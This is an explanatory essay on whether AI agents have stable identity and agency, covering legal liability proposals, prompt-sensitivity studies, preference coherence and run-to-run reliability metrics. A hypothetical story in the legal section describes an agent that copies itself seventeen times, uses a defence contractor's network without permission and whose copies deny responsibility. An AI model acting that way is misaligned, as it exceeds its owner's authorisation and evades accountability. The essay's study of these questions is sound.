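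Binding rules can make decisions more consistent. After the US Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which led to mandatory ranges for judges, differences between sentences fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business. But some discretion is worth keeping. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Weighted Noise* that bank supervisors' ratings contained noise that depended on the examiner, but predicted banks' later troubles better than a simple model using only hard data. Moderate limits on discretion made the ratings more accurate.

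Kahneman also recommended algorithms, partly because they always give the same answer to the same problem. This is true of a conventional pricing formula but not of a language model agent that samples its answers. An insurer that replaced its underwriters with such an agent might remove the differences between employees but still quote different prices for the same risk.

### Duties without agency

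A shell company may consist of a registration, a bank account and an address shared with hundreds of others. The law treats it as a single bearer of rights and duties, so it can own a house and owe tax on it. But if it has no staff and its owner makes every decision, it may not have the beliefs and goals of its own that agency requires.

Conversely, an unregistered gang could meet List's three conditions without being a legal person, because it may hold meetings, stick to its plans and punish members who ignore them.

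A registered company can also be an agent without the law treating it as responsible for what it did. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that the law should recognise corporate civil and even criminal liability to help avoid such gaps in responsibility.

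The legal practice that Perrier and Bennett treat as a corporation's anchor therefore determines only who bears its duties. Registration made the insurer the legal author of every underwriter's quote, but it did not make the quotes more alike.

### Legal identities for software agents

Software agents don't currently have this legal status. The law puts duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so O'Keefe (2025) says in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties* that telling them to follow the law is a bit like telling cows to follow it. An AI system also can't sit on the board of a Delaware corporation, because the state requires directors to be natural persons.

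Courts can still hold the company behind an agent responsible. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

This approach is harder to apply when several companies' agents work together. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent receives a request, divides it into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, often from different companies. She argues that the liability rules now under development assume a single agent and are already out of date.

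Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility. It isn't clear whether the original agent and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

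One remedy is to give agents identifiers. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with it can look up information about it. In the story, this could help investigators find out which instance authorised the connection. Arbel and colleagues think such proposals could provide thin identity, the link from an act to a responsible human, but not thick identity, which requires lasting units with coherent goals. If each of our ten refund runs had its own ID, we could tell which seven approved the refund and which three refused it, but we couldn't predict the next decision any better.

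Demand for such a system is growing. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who call for better infrastructure for AI agents, cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human.

The A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI systems would run, goes further than an ID. Its founders would have to disclose its human owners, and any change of ownership would go on public record. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that a court could seize its assets. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to penalise both the AI side of the business and its owner, since an agent may do harm that no human ordered or knew about. They say this requires AI systems to have goals that a penalty would set back, but not to be conscious.

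List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If the law can hold a company responsible over and above its members, he sees no principled reason why it could never hold an AI system responsible. He would have regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on their liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral agents is too onerous, and that agreements to transfer liability can fill gaps in responsibility only by relying on claims about group responsibility that need their own justification.

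List acknowledges that the comparison with companies also has a weak point, because people make up a group agent but usually only design and deploy an AI system. When a court fines a company, its managers may worry about their bonuses, reputations or jobs, and they can change how the company behaves. An A-corp's owner might respond in the same way, but the AI systems running it have no careers to protect. A fine gives them a reason to change only if they already care fairly consistently about something the money would have bought.

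Copying creates another difficulty, because an AI manager may be able to make a thousand working copies of itself overnight, while a company can't do this with its board. The registry could recognise only the copy with the valid certificate, which would settle who can sign contracts. But if the copies shared access to that certificate and then developed different goals, a single A-corp would be acting for several agents.

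An owner could also put a risky agent into an A-corp with almost no money, so that its victims would have nothing to collect. Legislators could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, though this would make A-corps more expensive to set up. The problem would be worse without human owners. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional. If such a corporation had no shareholders and no money, a victim who won in court might have nobody to collect from.

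We can partly test whether a legal unit for software contains an agent. Suppose our support agent ran its own A-corp, and a court announced a $500 fine for every genuine refund claim it refused. If the agent had been refusing 30% of genuine claims and now refused 2%, while still turning down false ones, a goal would explain how its decisions responded to the penalty. If it went on refusing 30%, the A-corp could still pay the fines, but they would not be deterring it.

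## What happens when the same request is worded differently

Having to pay for refusing genuine claims would give a support agent a reason to change its decisions, but a customer writing "my lamp arrived broken" instead of "my lamp came broken" would not. To test whether language models ignore such differences, researchers change the wording, layout or order of a request while trying to keep its meaning the same.

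Many of these experiments count how many questions a model answers correctly under each wording. Others use questions about values and preferences, which have more to do with agency. An agent can be wrong about many facts and still pursue a goal, but it is hard to attribute a goal to a system whose preferences change when the punctuation of a question changes.

### Accuracy on questions with right answers

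Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the layout of prompts (capital letters, punctuation, spacing and how options were numbered) but kept the instructions and worked examples the same. They tried ten randomly chosen layouts on each of 53 tasks and compared the best with the worst. The median difference in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they report was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model with 13 billion weights.

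Larger models and extra worked examples did not remove the problem, and a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least two points in a different one.

These results depend on how the researchers scored the answers. For their main figures, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, instead of letting it write a reply. This can misrepresent a model that would begin its reply with "The answer is". Such a model gives "A", "B", "C" and "D" very low probabilities as the first word, and the most probable of the four may not be the answer it would have gone on to write.

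In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring of this kind accounts for much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions. For most benchmarks they scored the answers twice, once with the usual automatic methods and once by asking another language model whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

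The difference was large for Gemma-2, a small model from Google, on a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC-Challenge. With the usual scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90%. The standard deviation across the 12 versions was 28 percentage points with the usual scoring and half a point when a language model judged the answers. The two methods gave similar results on a set of mathematics problems, where the usual scoring program already accepts equivalent expressions. This supports the view that crude scoring caused the variation.

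But a model can keep the same average while changing many of its answers. Suppose our support agent decides 90 of 100 claims correctly under each of two wordings but gets a different ten wrong each time. Its accuracy is the same, yet 20 customers would get a different decision under the other wording.

Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, with 12 answers to each. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average hardly moved, this was true of 14% of the questions. Answers may change more often than these figures show, because a question counts as stable even if the model gives 12 different wrong answers.

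The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, so ordinary sampling can't explain these changes, although in some cases two answers may have been so close that a slight change could switch them. Answers to the hardest questions seem to have been among the least stable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52%. Hua and colleagues make a good case that earlier work exaggerated the effect of wording on average scores, but their own data show a larger effect on individual answers, which are what a customer with a broken lamp receives.

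### Choosing who should survive

Answers to a moral dilemma can't be scored against a correct one. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) uses dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car can either carry on and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill three younger passengers. The prompt labels the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model has to pick one.

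Oh and Demberg first repeated a study by Takemoto, who had concluded that models share some human preferences, such as saving more lives. Using 50,000 dilemmas, they got almost the same results as he had for LLaMA-2-7B. But when they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

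This puzzled them, because a model that always picks (B) shouldn't appear to have any preferences about people. It did because Takemoto's program had distributed the characters unevenly between the two cases. In dilemmas about numbers, for example, choosing Case 1 meant favouring the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore have seemed to care about saving lives, and also to prefer pets to humans.

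Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested four models with 16 prompts each, using eight versions of the question with both kinds of label. The table shows how often changing one thing in the original prompt changed a model's choice, and the share of dilemmas in which a model made the same choice under all 16 prompts.

| Model | Changed when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Changed when the two outcomes swapped places | Same choice under all 16 prompts |
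|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

A model that chose at random between two options would change its choice about half the time when the prompt was reworded. In one comparison, LLaMA-2-7B changed 97% of its choices, which is far too many for random choice. It mostly chose Case 1 under the original prompt and always chose (B) under the reworded one, so it was following a rule about labels.

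Some of the changes may come from random sampling rather than wording, because Oh and Demberg ran the models at a temperature of 0.6. If a model picks one outcome with probability 0.94 however the question is phrased, two runs will differ 11% of the time (2 × 0.94 × 0.06). LLaMA-3.1-70B changed about 11% of its choices when the researchers altered only the marks separating the instructions from the dilemma, so sampling might explain all of those. Sampling can't plausibly explain the 37% that changed when they put the "Case 2" label first. A model with this much randomness and no sensitivity to wording would also make the same choice under all 16 prompts in about 37% of dilemmas (0.94¹⁶), roughly three times the share in the table.

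The larger model was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans rather than pets, and less consistent about matters such as physical fitness. The models were also highly accurate when one outcome killed people and the other spared them. Similarly, the students kept switching between two attractive lotteries but almost never switched when one was clearly better. LLaMA-3.1-70B may therefore, like many people, have a few firm priorities and no settled view on the rest. LLaMA-2-7B's answers show little except a tendency to choose certain labels.

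All four models are now old. The improvement from the smallest to the largest suggests that newer models may do better, but the four also differ in age and training, so size may not be the reason for the improvement.

### Personality questionnaires

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested more than two dozen models with 1 billion to over 600 billion weights. The models rated themselves from 1 to 5 on statements from two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. One measures five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and the other measures narcissism, psychopathy and a tendency to manipulate people.

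In the main experiment, each model answered the questions in 250 random orders at temperature zero. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of its answers to each question. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3.

This is less variation than the paper's title might suggest. If a model gives a statement 4 points nine times out of ten and 5 points the other time, the standard deviation is exactly 0.3. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden changes in behaviour, but three standard deviations here are only 0.9 of a point, less than the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". The smaller models varied a good deal more. Larger models also gave more extreme ratings, and Tosato and colleagues point out that this may make them look stable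 only because an answer near the end of the scale has less room to move.

The order of the questions mattered because the models could see the earlier questions and their own answers, so shuffling the questions changed what a model had already said about itself when it reached each one. A model that has just agreed that it finds fault with others may rate its kindness differently than if it had just agreed that it is helpful.

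The researchers asked paraphrased questions in two ways, either each on its own or with the model's earlier answers visible. Models with fewer than 50 billion weights varied much more when they could see those answers, whereas the four larger models in this comparison varied less. The larger models may have used the record to stay consistent, as a person might remember having called herself shy a minute ago. If so, a scaffold that keeps such records would help some models maintain a character and make others more erratic.

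For the larger models, paraphrasing each question 100 ways produced more variation than reordering did. Writing out reasoning before answering also made most models, including two 2025 versions of Claude, less consistent. The reasoning experiments used a temperature of 0.6, so each run could produce different arguments and end in a different rating.

Instructions to adopt a Buddhist monk persona made the ratings steadier than those of the standard helpful assistant, while instructions to adopt a persona with schizophrenia made them less steady. How much a model varies therefore depends partly on the character it is playing.

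Tosato and colleagues tested whether the models' answers varied because some statements make no sense for software, which would make any answer arbitrary. They reworded such statements, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, and the answers varied about as much as before. A more serious concern is that the models only described themselves. An agent might rate its helpfulness 4 one day and 5 the next while treating its customers the same way.

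### Preferences that form a ranking

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different conclusion from those two studies, finding that the preferences of large models fit together well enough to form something like a system of values. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event they would prefer, telling them to answer only "A" or "B".

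The researchers then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale. In their model, the value of an outcome varies around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If $x$ has an average value of 1 and $y$ has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. If one set of values predicts most of the choices, the preferences are coherent. This method allows for some inconsistency, as economists do when they study people.

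Mazeika and colleagues also looked for intransitive preferences, or cycles, like those that let a trader drain an agent's money. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three choices are cycles. The low rate is good evidence that the answers were not arbitrary.

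These results can be true of a model that Oh and Demberg would call unstable, because Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose our support agent always chooses a refund over a voucher when the refund is option A, but only 20% of the time when it is option B. Over both orders it chooses the refund 60% of the time, so the researchers would record a mild preference for refunds. That may be a fair summary of its overall leaning, but a customer sees the options in only one order, and her result depends heavily on which one.

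An agent's preferences can also be coherent without being stable. Under one wording, it might rank a refund first, a voucher second and a replacement third, but under another, put the replacement first. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so the agent would pass a test for cycles under each wording even though its values had changed between them. Mazeika and colleagues varied the presentation of the same comparison and report that larger models were more consistent, which makes such reversals less likely. However, swapping two options is a much milder test than using 16 prompts with different labels and instructions.

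A forced choice may also create the preference it is meant to measure, because a model that would otherwise decline to rank human lives has to produce a ranking if every other answer is ruled out. When Oh and Demberg first tested LLaMA-2-7B, about 20% of its answers were invalid, typically statements that it could not choose between two cases. They left these out of their analysis. In later tests, one of their prompts told models never to begin a reply with "I", to try to stop such refusals.

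The low rate of cycles weakens this objection. A model that made up its preferences at random when asked would produce many more cycles. But a tested model might be indifferent between outcomes that the experiment forces it to rank, which researchers could check by adding "no preference" as a third option. The ranking might also reflect what the model has learned about how people usually judge events, without influencing what it does. Mazeika and colleagues see their results as evidence that models have values in a meaningful sense. To support this fully, they would need to show that an agent with tools acts on the same ranking when nobody is asking about it.

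### A consistency score for agents

In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett turn their four identity conditions into scores. They add a fifth score, recovery, which measures how far an agent returns to its original description of itself after someone has misled it.

The consistency score uses paraphrases. For a single question asked in $K$ ways, it is

$$S = \frac{\text{pairs of answers that agree}}{K(K-1)/2}$$

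The agent's score on a question is the number of pairs of answers that agree, divided by the number of possible pairs. Suppose a customer asks in four ways whether she can return a lamp, and the agent says yes three times and no once. There are six pairs of answers. The three yeses form three pairs that agree, and each of the other three pairs contains the no, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. For several questions, the agent's score is the average of its scores on each question.

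This score is low considering that three of the four answers were the same. It also depends on the number of paraphrases. If the agent said yes to 75 out of 100 wordings, the share of yeses would be the same, but the score would be 0.62. Scores from tests with different numbers of paraphrases are therefore not directly comparable.

Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments, each designed around one of their measures. Every score was 0 or 1.

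| Experiment's main subject | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments. To measure it, Perrier and Bennett ask the agent about its name and role and count the answers that are close enough to a reference description. An answer just outside the limit is not counted, however many details it gets right. They acknowledge that a score of 0 does not mean a total lack of identity and that a less strict measure might help. In three of the experiments, the agent scored 0 for identifiability and 1 for persistence. An agent could get this result by describing itself the same way every time, but in words too far from the reference.

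Perrier and Bennett's score of 0 for consistency comes from the experiment that asked factual questions in different words. Their example asks for the capital of France. A score of 0 would mean that no two answers to any question agreed, which is hard to believe if the questions were this easy. It seems more likely that the method counted "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as different answers, the kind of scoring error that Hua and colleagues describe. Hua and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, the model that Perrier and Bennett used. It answered about 94% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, and the standard deviation across 12 versions of the instructions was less than one percentage point.

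GPT-4o-mini was the only model that played the agent. It also wrote the agent's profile, helped to score its identity and graded its plans. Any bias in how the model judges answers like its own could therefore affect several results at once. A fairer test would use several models, a separate judge and scores between 0 and 1.

In further tests, the agents had to fill in a plan, such as one for fixing a home Wi-Fi connection, while another model inserted irrelevant text. They planned well with tools, and also after a strong reminder of their identity, but identifiability was still 0 in almost every case. Agents with a memory of the previous session chose and described their tools less well than agents without one, even though both had perfect persistence scores.

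Perrier and Bennett conclude that the relationship between identity and planning is not straightforward. Some agents with an identifiability score of 0 planned well. This is evidence that agency doesn't require identifiability, but only if the scores are accurate. If they aren't, the experiments don't show that these agents lack an identity.

### Giving people and models the same rewordings

To show that models differ from people, researchers have to test both. Oh and Demberg cite Tjuatja and colleagues, who compared models' answers with what survey researchers know about people's. People are known to ignore some changes, such as typing errors and certain rearranged letters, but these changes had a statistically significant effect on the models' answers. So even if people and models are equally inconsistent overall, they may be sensitive to different changes. The wording of the disease problem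 changed people's choices, but a spelling mistake probably would not have.

However, a significant effect may be small, and the other experiments provide little evidence about people. The dilemmas come from a large online study called the Moral Machine, but Oh and Demberg did not ask people to answer them with different labels. They point out that experiments with people also need to balance the order of the options, in case participants tend to pick the last one. Tosato and colleagues contrast their models with humans, who they say have relatively stable views of themselves, but did not ask anyone to complete the questionnaires 250 times. The human standard deviations in their charts show how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers change.

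Comparisons are also difficult because a rewording can carry information. "My lamp arrived broken" implies that the damage happened before delivery and "my lamp is broken" doesn't, so an agent that approves the first claim and questions the second is responding to a real difference. In one of their prompts, Oh and Demberg ask which outcome is better "for you" instead of better "for autonomous driving". This is arguably a new question, and LLaMA-3.1-70B changed 14% of its choices in response. The labels "(A)" and "(B)" don't add any facts about the dilemma, but they might suggest an exam, and a person could also answer an exam question differently from a friend's question.

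Researchers can reduce this problem by having people check the wordings, as two members of Tosato's team did for the team's paraphrases. It would be better to have a separate group of people make decisions under each wording. If they also treat "arrived broken" and "is broken" differently, we have less reason to fault a model for doing the same.

### What stays the same inside the model

The weights don't change when a customer rewords her request, but the activity they produce does. Sclar and colleagues found that models' internal representations of a prompt retained information about its punctuation as well as its meaning. The easier it was to distinguish layouts from these representations, the more the model's accuracy tended to differ between layouts.

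This doesn't rule out a more stable trait or belief elsewhere in the network. Tosato and colleagues describe research by Chen and colleagues (2025) on "persona vectors", which might help to find one. A model's internal activity at a given moment is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If $h$ is the current activity and $v$ is the vector for a trait, then

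$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

measures how far the activity lies in that direction. Chen and colleagues showed that such measurements can track changes in a model's personality while people are using it and predict unwanted ones.

A persona vector is a tool for measuring a model's personality, not the personality itself. Its direction can stay fixed while the model's position along it rises and falls, and the vector is useful for tracking changes because that position can move. To learn whether a trait survives rewording, researchers would have to measure it under many paraphrases of the same request.

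Suppose researchers found a vector for generosity in our support agent and gave the agent 12 versions of one refund request. It approved eight and refused four. If $s$ was about 2 for the approvals and 0.5 for the refusals, the trait itself would vary with the wording. If $s$ stayed close to 2 in all 12, a representationalist could count the generosity as a lasting attitude, provided that changing $s$ also changed the agent's decisions.

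Similar tests for belief need a reliable way to read beliefs from a model's activity. The programs that failed on negated statements are not reliable enough, because if one gave different readings for two paraphrases, we couldn't tell whether the model's belief had changed or the program had made a mistake.

Tosato and colleagues used the models' own probabilities to calculate perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. For a single answer with probability $p$, perplexity is $1/p$, so an answer with probability 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25 and a certain answer has a perplexity of 1. Questions with higher perplexity tended to get more variable answers. But when the models reasoned before answering, perplexity generally fell while the answers became more variable. A model may reason its way to a 4 in one run and a 2 in another and be equally confident in both, so its confidence when it answers is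 a poor guide to whether it would give the same answer again.

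## What happens when the same agent is run many times

Running an agent again on the same prompt is the surest way to find out whether it would give the same answer. If the answers differ, the cause may be the random draw of tokens or the computers that run the model.

### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software picks the top-scoring token at every step, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test of this. The company gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

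The cause is a combination of rounding and other people's requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds the result back to 100 both times. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

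A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. All thousand texts were then identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

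This counts against Perrier and Bennett's claim that the "core ontology" of a language model agent is stochastic, at least if they mean that randomness is unavoidable. An operator can switch off the random draw and remove the remaining variation by accepting a slower service. Few operators do both, and according to Thinking Machines, the output of nearly all services that run language models varies with the load on their servers. So the randomness customers see mostly results from how companies choose to run the models.

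Removing sampling randomness would make an agent repeatable but would not improve its decisions. Messing's point about temperature zero implies that a slight rewording could still change a close decision, and would do so in the same way every time.

### Counting the runs that all succeed

Most agents in use vary from run to run, and an average success rate doesn't show how much. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works, but an agent handling a customer's refund request usually gets one attempt.

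Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One is erratic and has a 60% chance of solving any given task on each run. The other is predictable and always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| At least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| Eight successes in eight runs (pass^8) | 0.017 | 0.60 |

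For the erratic agent, pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or about 0.017. Only the predictable agent has a stable profile of abilities. A shop could learn from watching it which tasks it can do, and leave the rest to human staff. Watching the erratic agent wouldn't help the shop choose tasks for it, because it is equally likely to fail at any of them.

In practice, researchers run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and estimate

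$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If we count an approval as a success, the support agent's seven approvals in ten runs give 21 successful pairs out of 45, so pass^2 is 0.47. For groups of three, the figure is 35 out of 120, or 0.29.

An agent that fails at a task every time gets a pass^k of zero on it, even though it is perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore use a separate measure of consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion $\hat p$ of its runs, its score on that task is

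$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 if every run ends the same way, whether in success or failure, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The support agent scores 0.16. Over very many runs, the erratic agent would score 0.04 and the predictable agent 1. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.23, because results from a few runs are often lopsided by chance. Scores from few runs therefore make erratic agents look steadier than they are.

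### How steady recent agents are

According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of runs on the shop tasks in *τ-bench* in 2024, but had only a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, that chance would have been 2%. So it was somewhere between our two agents. It could nearly always do some tasks and was unpredictable on others.

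*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives figures for newer models, which attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times.

| Model | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Estimated chance of solving a task in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

These models could do most of the tasks, but not reliably. GPT-6 Astra was much closer to the predictable agent. It succeeded in 58.3% of runs, and its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs of a task was 46.9%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, that chance would have been about 0.002%. If we pick one of its successful runs at random, there is about an 80% chance (46.9/58.3) that 19 more runs of that task would all succeed. Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by success in all 20 runs, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%.

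An agent's consistency also depends on the task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks than on the "stop" tasks, while the opposite was true of Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 "divert" tasks on every attempt. A single consistency score can hide these differences, just as a child's average aggressiveness doesn't show when he becomes aggressive.

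Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Consistency of outcome was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers abilities such as coping with faulty tools, improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy improved a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

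On one set of tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency score of 0.61, and on another it had 79.5% and 0.84, according to the page *Agent: GPT-5.5* on the study's online dashboard. The consistency scores combine the consistency of its outcomes, actions and costs.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so token sampling can't explain most of the variation in those models. But reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their usual settings. The runs also weren't exact repetitions, because the simulated airline customers could phrase things differently in each conversation and the web can change between searches. Some of the inconsistency may therefore be prompt sensitivity or a reaction to new information.

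The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. The changing order matters to an auditor who has to check each step, but it is weak evidence against agency, since an agent can pursue one goal by different means. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such flexibility can be useful, and that a brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time. Inconsistent outcomes are harder to excuse, as in their example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two.

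### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether highly capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. To find out, they run one trained model many times and split its error into bias, the distance between its average result and the correct one, and variance, the spread of its results around that average. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

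$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose the customer is entitled to her refund, and we score an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The support agent's average is 0.7, which is 0.3 too low, so its squared bias is 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These add up to a total error of 0.30, so its incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. An agent that always refused would have an incoherence of zero, because it would make the same mistake every time. Of the two agents that succeed 60% of the time, the erratic one has an incoherence of 0.6 and the predictable one has zero.

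If we pick a failure at random from yes-or-no results like these, incoherence is the chance that another run of the same task would succeed. It describes the errors an agent makes rather than how often it makes them, so even a very good agent can score very high. An agent that approves each genuine claim 99% of the time has an incoherence of 0.99, because its few refusals are all flukes. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can make fewer errors and still become more incoherent.

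Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and several sizes of Qwen3 on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 runs per question. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so they compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, since a run may become long because the model has got into difficulty.

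On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. The largest of these models had 32 billion weights, and all the models in the study date from 2025, so the results are limited evidence about current systems.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged several answers to the same question. Averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. A scaffold could similarly run the support agent nine times before it replies and use the majority decision. An agent that approves a claim 70% of the time would then approve it 90% of the time. But if it approved a valid claim only 40% of the time, voting would reduce that to 27%, because majority voting makes the agent's more frequent answer even more frequent.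 Voting also can't help after the agent has sent the money, and Hägele and colleagues note that many actions in the real world can't be undone.

### Whether variable errors mean variable goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably do so inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. But variable results can also come from a stable goal and unreliable skills, as when a poor archer aims every arrow at the target and they land all over the field.

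Suppose the support agent's three refusals happened because it mistyped the order number, found no record of the sale and concluded that the claim was false. Its goal was then the same in all ten runs, and only its typing varied. Now suppose that in those three runs it was looking for an excuse to keep the shop's money. In that case, its goal varied. The variance is 0.21 either way, so we can't use it to determine which happened.

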